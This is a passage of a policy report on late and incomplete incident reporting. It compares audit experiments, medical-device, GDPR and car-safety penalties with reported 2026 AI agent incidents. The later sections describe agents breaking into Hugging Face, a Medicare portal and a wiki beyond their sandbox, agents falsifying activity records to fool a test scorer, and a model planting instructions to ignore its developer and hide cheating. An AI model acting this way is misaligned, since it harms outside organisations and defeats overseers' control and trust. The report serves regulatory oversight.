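An Article 52 notice about training compute would be easier to check against another company's records. A cloud company that rents a developer 20,000 chips for 60 days knows roughly how much computing power it has supplied. If the law required the cloud company to send that figure to the Commission, the developer would know that the Commission could spot a missing notice within weeks. None of the three laws requires this. Such a rule wouldn't cover developers that own their data centers, although chip manufacturers could report large sales.

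Regulators could also send letters like these at little cost. The Commission could tell every provider in writing that it will request the incident logs for a particular quarter. The Danish results suggest that some providers would then report incidents they might otherwise have withheld. A similar letter from California would be less convincing, because the state cannot routinely inspect those logs.

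### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The third experiment concerns companies in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must have an auditor measure their emissions during three visits a year. The auditor sends the regulator a report by 15 February of the following year. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit. They randomly placed 233 of them under new rules:

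- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched those of the engineers. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

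Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The difference in pay and supervision therefore changed how they reported, and the result does not depend on the new scheme having attracted more honest firms.

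The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, presumably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. More accurate reports thus made the existing penalties more effective.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If the state assigned the auditor but nobody repeated the readings, a factory could still bribe the auditor. If the fee were too low to pay for laboratory tests, even an honest auditor would struggle to do the work. They estimate that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, well above the usual price, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

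For AI, the result matters most in places that require outside audits, as Illinois will from 2028. An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to accept the developer's account of when it discovered an incident. Having the state assign and pay the auditor would remove much of that pressure, but the evidence from Gujarat suggests that doing so without also checking the auditor's work would be risky.

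A second auditor could check the first auditor's report by rereading a random fifth of the developer's incident tickets and seeing whether the dates match. This would have to differ from a pollution check, in which an engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again, because nobody can observe the moment of discovery a second time.

#### Factories that filed nothing

About 30% of the factories filed no audit report, and the new rules did not noticeably change that. In the first year, 70% of factories under the new rules filed a report, compared with 74% of the others. In the second year, the shares were 70% and 64%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

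On paper, the regulator could close a factory for not filing and cut off its water and electricity. Factories that didn't file usually claimed that the audit requirement did not apply to them. Some were probably right, since the regulator had previously exempted some of them and others had changed their products or closed. The 30% figure therefore overstates how many broke the law.

This is the closest any of the three experiments comes to a missing notification. Better auditors made the reports more truthful, but they could do little about a factory that never sent one. An AI developer accused of hiding an incident will probably start with a similar excuse, arguing that the event was not notifiable.

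### From parents and factories to AI developers

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries, and a frontier AI developer is very different from a small textile factory. Some of the differences could make the measures they tested work better on AI developers, and others could make them work worse.

Large developers have legal departments that can work out the expected penalty, which makes them more likely than a busy parent to treat a fine as a price. But the parents were spending their own money and deciding for themselves. In a company, the shareholders bear the fine, while an engineer or lawyer who hides an incident may lose their career. If staff refuse to go along with a delay, the company may report on time even when the penalty is too small to matter to it.

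Over the first few weeks of the fine, the parents could also come late repeatedly and learn that nothing worse than a small charge followed. A developer might have only one reportable incident in several years, so it will have to judge the risk from legal advice and from what happened to other companies. The first few enforcement cases could therefore shape expectations for the whole industry.

Denmark has far too many taxpayers to audit them all, so its tax authority relies on people believing that they might be audited. There are only a handful of large frontier developers, so a regulator could inspect all of them every year. But with so few companies, repeating these experiments on AI developers would not give a clear answer. If a regulator sent warning letters to three developers and not to three others, one unusual company could decide the result.

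None of the experiments involved a rare event that could kill many people. A late parent keeps a teacher waiting for perhaps half an hour. An AI developer may gain tens of millions of dollars from a delay, and in the worst case people may die as a result. Executives might report sooner because they fear such an outcome, or hide more because they fear being blamed for it. Experiments with small fines for everyday lateness don't show which effect would be stronger.

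The experiments also provide very little evidence on how long delays last. The day-care study counted late pick-ups, the Danish one measured undeclared income, and the Gujarat one recorded whether a factory had filed but not how late. They therefore cannot show how high a daily penalty would have to be to make a developer report on day 16 instead of day 60.

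## Late reporting in other regulated industries

Regulators of medical devices, personal data and cars keep dated records of companies' reports, and these records can show how long a delay lasted. Some of these regulators have also fined companies for late or incomplete reports.

### Medical devices

In the United States, a medical-device manufacturer has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after learning that one of its devices malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the day the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the day the FDA received the report, for 4,432,548 such reports. The reports came from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022.

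| Time between the two dates | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the press release for the study, says over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that total counts every report without a valid date as late. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, or 13.5% of all reports and 16% of those with valid dates.

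Two-thirds of the demonstrably late reports took more than six months. This is consistent with the theory that a flat penalty gives a company little reason to hurry once it has missed the deadline. But the researchers could not determine why manufacturers reported late, and some manufacturers may have discovered an old backlog.

Manufacturers were late in reporting 7.4% of deaths, compared with 12.8% of injuries and 14% of malfunctions. However, late reports were more common for high-risk devices (22.4% of reports with valid dates) than for low-risk ones (6.9%).

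More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and concerned just 13 devices. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a typical manufacturer reports late, and the FDA could prevent much of the late reporting by dealing with those three companies. Because there are only a handful of large AI developers, one company's habits could skew the overall rate for AI in the same way.

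The researchers could measure delay only because manufacturers have to tell the FDA when they learned of an event. California's form for AI incidents does not have to ask for that date. Almost one in six device reports to the FDA had no usable date, which suggests that Cal OES would need to send back incomplete forms as well as add the question. Even on a complete form, a company could hide a delay by entering a later date.

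An editorial published with the study argues that the FDA should rely less on manufacturers and support active surveillance using data from routine medical care. The nearest equivalent for AI incidents would be an authority that regularly inspects developers' logs.

### Late notices of data breaches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours to notify its regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach. New York will also give AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

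Twitter missed the GDPR deadline by about two days. A bug had made protected posts public when people using its Android app changed their email address, and it affected at least 88,726 users in Europe. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Decision exercising corrective powers made under the Data Protection Act 2018* (2021) gives the timeline:

- On 26 December 2018, an outside contractor received a report of the bug.
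- On 29 December, the contractor passed its assessment to Twitter Inc. in the United States.
- On 2 January 2019, Twitter Inc. began an internal review.
- On 3 January, it concluded that the bug was potentially a personal data breach.
- On 4 January, staff opened an incident ticket but forgot to add the data protection officer of Twitter's Irish company, which was legally responsible for notifying.
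- On 7 January, the Irish company learned of the breach.
- On 8 January, it notified the regulator.

Twitter argued that its Irish company had become aware on 7 January and had therefore reported within a day. The regulator decided that the company ought to have known by 3 January, when Twitter Inc. recognized the potential breach. Lawyers writing on Inside Privacy call this constructive awareness, meaning that a company counts as aware if it would have known had its procedures worked. The regulator also rejected the holidays as an excuse for starting the internal review late, because Twitter's services had kept running.

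A similar approach in California would settle much of the argument over when a developer "discovers" an incident. In the factory example, the 15 days would probably start on 4 March. California's courts do not have to follow an Irish decision about privacy law, but its reasoning is sensible.

Twitter disclosed the delay in its own notification and said that its staff had not appreciated the severity of the bug until 3 January. The regulator opened its inquiry two weeks after receiving the notification. The regulator also found that Twitter had not properly documented the breach or the reasons for the delay, which is a separate infringement of the GDPR. A similar rule for AI incidents would require a developer to record why it was late while its staff still remembered the reasons.

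After nearly two years, the regulator fined Twitter $500,000 (€450,000) for both infringements. A Dublin court confirmed the fine in October 2021 (Data Protection Commission, *Confirmation of Fine*, 2021). The legal maximum was $60 million, or 2% of annual turnover (Humphries and Halpin, *Irish watchdog fines Twitter in landmark for EU data privacy regime*, 2020), so Twitter paid about 0.8% of it.

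Other European regulators wanted a much larger fine. Ireland had first proposed $150,000 to $300,000, while Germany suggested €7.3 million to €22 million and Austria at least €25 million, more than 90 times the top of Ireland's range. Some regulators also wanted Ireland to consider further infringements, which may explain part of the gap. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, told Ireland to increase the fine but let it choose the amount. The Irish civil-liberties group ICCL complained in its statement *Today’s Twitter decision exposes a dismal view that Europe’s GDPR enforcers have* (2020) that the final fine was only marginally higher than the original proposal.

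Booking.com reported a data breach to the Dutch regulator 22 days late. In December 2018, criminals telephoned 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates and persuaded staff to reveal their log-in details for a Booking.com system, which gave them access to the data of 4,109 people, including the credit card details of 283. According to the EDPB's *Dutch SA fines Booking.com for delay in reporting data breach*, the company learned of the breach on 13 January 2019 and notified the regulator on 7 February, three days after it told the affected customers. The regulator fined it €475,000 in December 2020 and announced the decision the following year.

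Booking.com's delay was about eleven times as long as Twitter's, but its fine was only slightly higher. The comparison is rough because different regulators set the fines, Twitter's breach affected more people, and Twitter's fine also covered poor documentation. Still, the length of the delay seems to have had little influence on the fines. These cases suggest that fines under the AI Act may not rise steadily with each week of delay.

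### Late and incomplete reports about cars

American carmakers must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. General Motors (GM) took years to report an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting the car's power and preventing the airbags from inflating. The switch was linked to 13 deaths. PBS reported that GM knew about the defect as early as November 2009 but first notified NHTSA in February 2014.

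GM's own filings drew attention to the delay. It sent a first report on 7 February and a detailed chronology on 24 February, and NHTSA opened an investigation into the timing two days later. In a 2014 settlement, NHTSA's *Consent Order*, GM admitted that it had broken the five-day rule and agreed to pay $35 million, the legal maximum for a related series of violations. This was the largest penalty any company had paid in an NHTSA recall investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty*.

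Without that maximum, GM could have owed up to about $15.3 billion, because the law treated each vehicle as a separate violation with a penalty of up to $7,000 and the recall covered 2,190,934 vehicles. The cap reduced GM's potential penalty by 99.8%. Even if a California court accepted that each day of delay was a separate violation, a legislature could limit the total in the same way.

GM's revenue was about $155 billion in 2013, which means it took in $35 million roughly every two hours.

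The settlement also included a daily penalty. GM had not fully answered a set of questions from NHTSA by 3 April 2014, so it owed $7,000 for each further day until it delivered a report on its internal investigation. If it delivered the report on the last permitted day, 30 June, it would owe $616,000 for 88 days. GM took in $7,000 in revenue about every 1.4 seconds, so the daily charge gave it almost no financial reason to hurry.

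Other terms of the settlement probably did more to prevent future delays. GM could no longer wait until it had found the precise cause of a defect, or a way to repair it, before meeting to discuss a possible recall. For a year, it also had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue its investigators were considering. Under similar terms, an AI developer could not delay a report by investigating slowly, and the authority would learn of possible incidents before any deadline had passed.

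The settlement did not protect GM from criminal charges. In 2015, GM agreed to pay $900 million, almost 26 times the civil penalty, to resolve a federal criminal case over its concealment of the defect.

#### A crash report that left out the worst part

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by GM, reported a crash on time but omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked the pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

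NHTSA required a report within one day and an update on the tenth day. Cruise filed reports on 3 and 11 October but did not mention the dragging until an updated report on 3 November. In its *Consent Order* with Cruise, NHTSA claims that the company knew what had happened when it filed the first two reports. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million.

NHTSA discovered the omission by watching a crash video it had requested from Cruise. An authority that receives only a written summary of an AI incident cannot check for omissions this way. It could request the relevant logs with the report, at least for the most serious incidents.

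How lenient Cruise's penalty was depends on the maximum used. For violations of this kind, the U.S. Code allows up to $21,000 per day and $105 million for a related series, before adjustment for inflation. The penalty was 1.4% of the $105 million maximum, but it exceeded the total daily maximum for the two incomplete reports. The first was incomplete for 31 days and the second for 23, which comes to about $1.1 million at $21,000 per day. However, the settlement also covered Cruise's other crash reports, including four that it had to correct.

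Cruise lost much more from the crash than from the penalty. Fortune (2024) reports that California revoked Cruise's license to operate driverless cars, and that Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its vehicles. Most of this was a response to the danger rather than to the incomplete reports, so it is weak evidence of what a company loses by reporting badly.

NHTSA can also spot late reports by comparing their dates with the dates of the crashes. In August 2025, it opened an audit of Tesla after noticing that many of the company's crash reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The audit shows how an authority can question late reports without a whistleblower or victim coming forward, though an audit is not a finding that a company broke the law.

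### The four penalties compared

The table uses GM's 2013 revenue for GM, the parent group's 2019 revenue (about $15 billion) for Booking.com, and GM's 2023 revenue (about $172 billion) for Cruise, which GM owned. Twitter's revenue of about $3 billion is calculated from its maximum fine.

| | Twitter | Booking.com | General Motors | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | Five working days | One day, with an update on the tenth day |
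| Failure | About 2 days late | 22 days late | More than four years late | Dragging omitted for 31 days |
| What revealed it | Company's own notification | Company's own notification | Company's own reports, then an investigation | Video requested by the regulator |
| Penalty | $500,000 | €475,000 (about $577,000) | $35 million | $1.5 million |
| Legal maximum | $60 million | About $300 million, if group turnover counts | $35 million | $105 million for a related series |
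| Share of maximum | 0.8% | 0.2% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Share of annual revenue | 0.017% | 0.004% | 0.023% | 0.0009% of GM's |

GM paid the maximum penalty it faced and Twitter paid less than a hundredth of its own maximum, yet each penalty was around 0.02% of the company's annual revenue. A penalty's share of the legal maximum is therefore a poor measure of its burden on a company.

### Failures that nobody detected

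All of this evidence leaves out companies that broke the rules without getting caught.

Suppose 100 reportable incidents occur. Companies report 60 on time and 20 late, and hide the other 20. The regulator receives 80 reports and calculates that 25% were late, although companies broke the rules in 40% of cases. If they had reported the 20 hidden incidents late, the measured rate would have risen to 40%, even though the regulator would have learned about every incident. A low rate of late reports can therefore mean that companies are punctual or that they are hiding the incidents they would have reported late.

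Surveys of health professionals suggest that many device problems go unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* estimates that about 45% of health professionals had encountered an adverse event involving a medical device, but only about 17% had reported one. The two estimates come from different sets of surveys with widely varying results, and colleagues may have reported some of the events. Both estimates cover hospital staff rather than manufacturers, who have a stricter duty to report and more to lose by reporting.

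The reports that do arrive may contain too little information to be useful. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 adverse event reports about devices that use AI or machine learning and found substantial gaps in important fields.

In all four penalty cases, the company had already given the regulator something to examine. Twitter, Booking.com and GM had sent late notifications, and Cruise had supplied a video. None began with a company that had said nothing, which would be the hardest kind of case for an authority to detect.

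This makes the four fines an uncertain guide to what an AI developer should expect. Regulators may go easier on a company that comes forward late than on one they catch hiding an incident, so the fines may understate what a developer risks by concealing one. But all four are well-known cases that ended in a penalty. Regulators may often respond to a slightly late report with a warning or no action, and including those cases would lower the average.

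### What the fines imply for a 3% cap

The AI Act's 3% cap resembles the GDPR's 2% cap for late notifications, so the two data-breach fines are the most useful comparison. The table takes the fraction of the GDPR maximum that each regulator imposed and applies it to the €600 million maximum fine for an AI provider with a turnover of €20 billion.

| If the Commission used the same share of the maximum as | Fine |
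|---|---|
| The Dutch regulator for Booking.com | About €1 million |
| The Irish regulator for Twitter | €5 million |
| The German proposal for Twitter | €82 million to €245 million |
| The Austrian proposal for Twitter | At least €278 million |

A European fine at the Dutch or Irish level would be in the same range as the penalties in California and New York, and would not deter a delay worth €30 million even if the Commission caught every late provider. A fine at the German or Austrian level could deter such a delay if the chance of punishment was reasonably high. Providers cannot tell from the 3% cap which level the Commission will choose.

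A fine in a serious case may well exceed €5 million. The Twitter and Booking.com breaches exposed personal data, whereas a serious incident under the AI Act could involve deaths or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission will also have only a few large providers to supervise, and may want its first fines to warn the others. Both companies eventually disclosed their breaches, so a provider that hid an incident permanently could expect less leniency.

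On the other hand, the Irish and Dutch fines were not unusually low for fines under the GDPR. Booking.com's ranks 254th of the 3,059 in Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, which makes it larger than about 92% of them. Many of the smaller fines presumably went to much smaller organizations, but evidently regulators rarely use their power to impose very large fines.

Twitter's fine rose only because other national regulators objected. Under the AI Act, the Commission sets the fine, and no other regulator can force it to set a higher one. The Court of Justice can increase a fine, but only if the case reaches it, and a provider that receives a small fine has little reason to appeal.

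## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks on its own. These cases give some idea of the industry's disclosure lag, the time between an event and the day the authority or the affected party learns of it.

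A long lag does not prove that a developer missed a legal deadline, because the developer may have discovered the event late or had no duty to report it.

### The cases and their dates

All dates in the table are in 2026, and dashes mark missing information. The lag runs to the day the developer contacted the affected party or, if that date is missing, to the day the public found out.

| Case | Event | Who noticed | Developer knew | Affected party told | Authority told | Public told | Lag |
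|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | — | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | 10 September | 15 September | Late September | 83 days |
| OpenAI: German wiki | May | OpenAI and outside researchers | Weeks before the public | — | — | 4 September | 3 to 4 months |
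| OpenAI: files uploaded to public hosting sites | January and April | OpenAI | — | — | — | 16 September | About 8 and 5 months |
| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | — | — | — | — | 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| Meta: outside systems | — | — | — | — | — | Soon after OpenAI's July disclosure | Months |

The Hugging Face and Medicare cases are the best documented. Most of the Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Medicare dates come from emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in July. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported their incidents months after they happened.

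### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, detected and stopped the intrusion. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI's own security alert on 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the next day from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that OpenAI's agents had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them because the attacker had used them, which was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were the attacker.

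In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate for OpenAI's own network, but it was a reply from the victim, Hugging Face, that linked the activity to the attack. Without that reply, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

OpenAI had also seen earlier signs of trouble in late May, when an internal team noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, both of which OpenAI had tried to prevent. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their importance, and the company resumed its tests after some repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

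The same failure of communication counted against Twitter in the Irish data-breach case. However, the May observations could not have started a deadline for reporting the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack had not happened yet. They matter only if a law also requires developers to report the escape itself, in which case OpenAI would have had something to report about eight weeks before its public statement of 21 July.

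The nine-day lag also applies only to Hugging Face. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it would "continue to notify service owners directly", so some owners may have waited longer than Hugging Face to be told.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice. OpenAI found the incident during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

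OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the agent got in, whether counted in San Francisco or Australian time. The figure most often quoted is 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That count mixes the two time zones. It starts on 18 June, the date in San Francisco when the agent got in, and ends on 10 September, the date in Australia when the email arrived at 2:42 a.m. It was still 9 September in San Francisco.

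It helps to split this lag into two parts:

disclosure lag = time to discover the event + time to tell someone.

In the Medicare incident, OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency. In the Hugging Face incident, it took nine days to discover its role and less than a day to tell Hugging Face. A deadline that starts at discovery limits only the time between discovery and notification, so a company could take many months to discover an incident and still meet the deadline by reporting it at once.

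OpenAI's email also went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. It took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

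Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. He said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here". The government was responsible for some of the delay after 10 September. A law that names one recipient, as SB 53 names Cal OES, tells the developer where to send a notification but doesn't ensure that anyone reads it promptly.

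The date the public found out is an even poorer measure of how quickly the developer acted. On 18 September, the head of security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. An affected party may have good reason to want time for repairs before an announcement.

### Incidents that outsiders made public

The takeover of the German wiki became public because outsiders found evidence of it on the site. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective counted roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

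OpenAI officials already knew about the wiki and had decided not to disclose it, according to a Reuters story in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. Reuters also reported that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages.

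The incident on DSEwiki was easy to spot because a site that normally gets two edits a year had thousands of new posts. The same number of posts on a busy site might have gone unnoticed. Outsiders are therefore likely to find the more conspicuous incidents, which may not be the most dangerous.

### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

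KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons for this result: the attack did not kill or injure anyone or cause a catastrophe, and the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

Two of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident, the theft of model weights and the loss of control of a model, require injuries. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but there were no injuries, so neither category applies. The category for catastrophic harm does not fit either, because OpenAI described access to limited private data and some company credentials, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

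The exclusion for tests is a weaker reason because it applies only to the fourth category, deception of the developer, and covers only tests designed to provoke that deception. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests hacking ability. If the agents also deceived OpenAI, the test's designers had not asked them to do so.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own activity. Some of these attempts succeeded in roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, always on a small scale.

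An attorney general could argue that this was deception outside a test designed to provoke it. But the agents mainly tried to fool the test's automated scorer, which is not obviously the same as subverting OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a few small falsifications are weak evidence of that. Cal OES was probably right about the law as written, although Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation.

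A case from OpenAI's training runs may come closer to the fourth category. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that an unreleased model wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. According to Reuters, the instructions also told the model to conceal cheating. Because this happened in training, the exclusion for tests would not apply. It is debatable whether the behavior increased catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential, so the public would not know if OpenAI had sent one.

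OpenAI may also have to cover the Hugging Face attack in the regular summary of risks from internal use that it sends to Cal OES. The main model in the attack was for internal research only, and OpenAI said in July that it would take the incident to its safety committees after completing its review. If the committees assess catastrophic risk, the result belongs in the next summary.

#### Agreement that the law is too narrow

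State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The same article says the Anthropic and Meta incidents did not trigger SB 53 either. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that legislators should expand the current laws.

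California requires a company that suffers a data breach to disclose it, but KQED points out that no similar public disclosure rule covers the AI developer. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the company whose agents broke in can therefore legally stay silent, even if the victim has to disclose the breach.

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The reporting threshold is so high that a developer could have several serious escapes, report none of them and still comply.

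### The same facts under EU and New York law

The Hugging Face attack fits the European rules better. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies to it. An intrusion into another company's live systems looks like such a breach even though nobody was hurt. If OpenAI learned of the intrusion on 20 July, its deadline was 25 July.

OpenAI's public statement of 21 July came before that deadline, but a public statement does not count as a notification. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is unclear whether those authorities included the AI Office.

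OpenAI could also argue that it had nothing to report under EU law, because the AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market and the main model in the attack was never meant for release. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a second model that took part and copied some private test data, if OpenAI offered it in the EU at the time. If OpenAI did miss the deadline, fining it would raise the same problem as fining other breaches from before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

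The Medicare breach is harder to classify because the Code does not settle whether it counts as "serious". The agent entered a government system without permission, but Services Australia rated the impact as low, and there was no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that the wiki, a site full of agents' posts, fits neither the Code's rules on security breaches nor its rules on serious harm.

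New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Its list of incidents nearly matches California's, so the Hugging Face attack would probably fall below its threshold too. The act's shorter deadline and reasonable-belief test would not change this, because they apply only to incidents on the list.

The next table shows what the deadlines would have been if all three sets of rules had been in force and had covered both incidents.

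| Rule | Hugging Face, known on 20 July | Medicare, known on 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 23 July | 15 August |
| Code of Practice, five days | 25 July | 17 August |
| California, 15 days | 4 August | 27 August |

OpenAI would have met every deadline for the Hugging Face incident if it had notified the authorities on the day it told the public. The Services Australia incident was less damaging, but OpenAI would have missed every deadline for it, by between 14 and 26 days, if it had notified the authorities on the day it emailed the agency.

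Australia set up a taskforce to check, among other things, whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. Government sources initially thought this unlikely, according to *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian-language article in The Insider that cites the broadcaster ABC. So even an 83-day lag that a prime minister publicly condemned may not have broken any reporting law.

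### OpenAI's own deadlines

On 16 September, OpenAI published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary set of rules for disclosing unintended behavior by its models. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks:

- OpenAI publishes a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
- It publishes a case that needs a minor investigation within 12 business days.
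- A case that needs a larger investigation takes longer. This track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but legal, security or responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. If reviewers overrule an employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident, the employee can take the matter to senior leadership.

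The framework's two fixed limits of six and 12 business days are comparable to California's 15-day deadline, since they equal eight to ten and 16 to 18 calendar days. The framework also covers far more kinds of behavior than SB 53 does. OpenAI released six reports with it, and none of the events had to injure anyone to qualify for reporting. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that the company hoped the framework would help shape shared standards and regulations.

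The main weakness is that the slow track covers the cases in which someone outside the company most needs to know. The Medicare breach was not among the six reports, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. Tom's Hardware suggests the slow track is why. If OpenAI had applied the 12-day limit from 12 August, it would have published the case by 28 August, almost two weeks before it emailed Services Australia.

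Publishing that early could have led other hackers to attack the portal before anyone repaired it. That risk justifies delaying publication, but not delaying the warning to the agency. A better rule would set a short deadline for telling the affected party and a later one for telling the public.

There is also no legal penalty for breaking OpenAI's September framework, which appears to be separate from the published safety framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow. If OpenAI wrote the same deadlines into its SB 53 framework, the attorney general could enforce them, which may be a reason for a company to leave them out.

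### Who notices, and how many incidents stay hidden

In the cases with a known history, the victim's security team, outside researchers or the developer's own staff noticed the incident first. No public authority did. The victim noticed quickly when it was a technology company with a capable security team, but a government agency learned of its breach only from an email 83 days later. These cases are too few to predict who will discover the next incident, but they suggest that regulators should not count on every victim to raise the alarm.

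Much of the evidence about what OpenAI knew comes from OpenAI. METR's researchers, Wijk and colleagues, spent six days at the company, and their agreement limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. That excluded the warning signs in May and the discovery on 19 and 20 July. OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were also outside their scope, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers say they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but these concern the agents' behavior, and they could not say whether OpenAI should have acted sooner.

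METR has since called for deeper independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that a narrower first one could establish the basic facts sooner.

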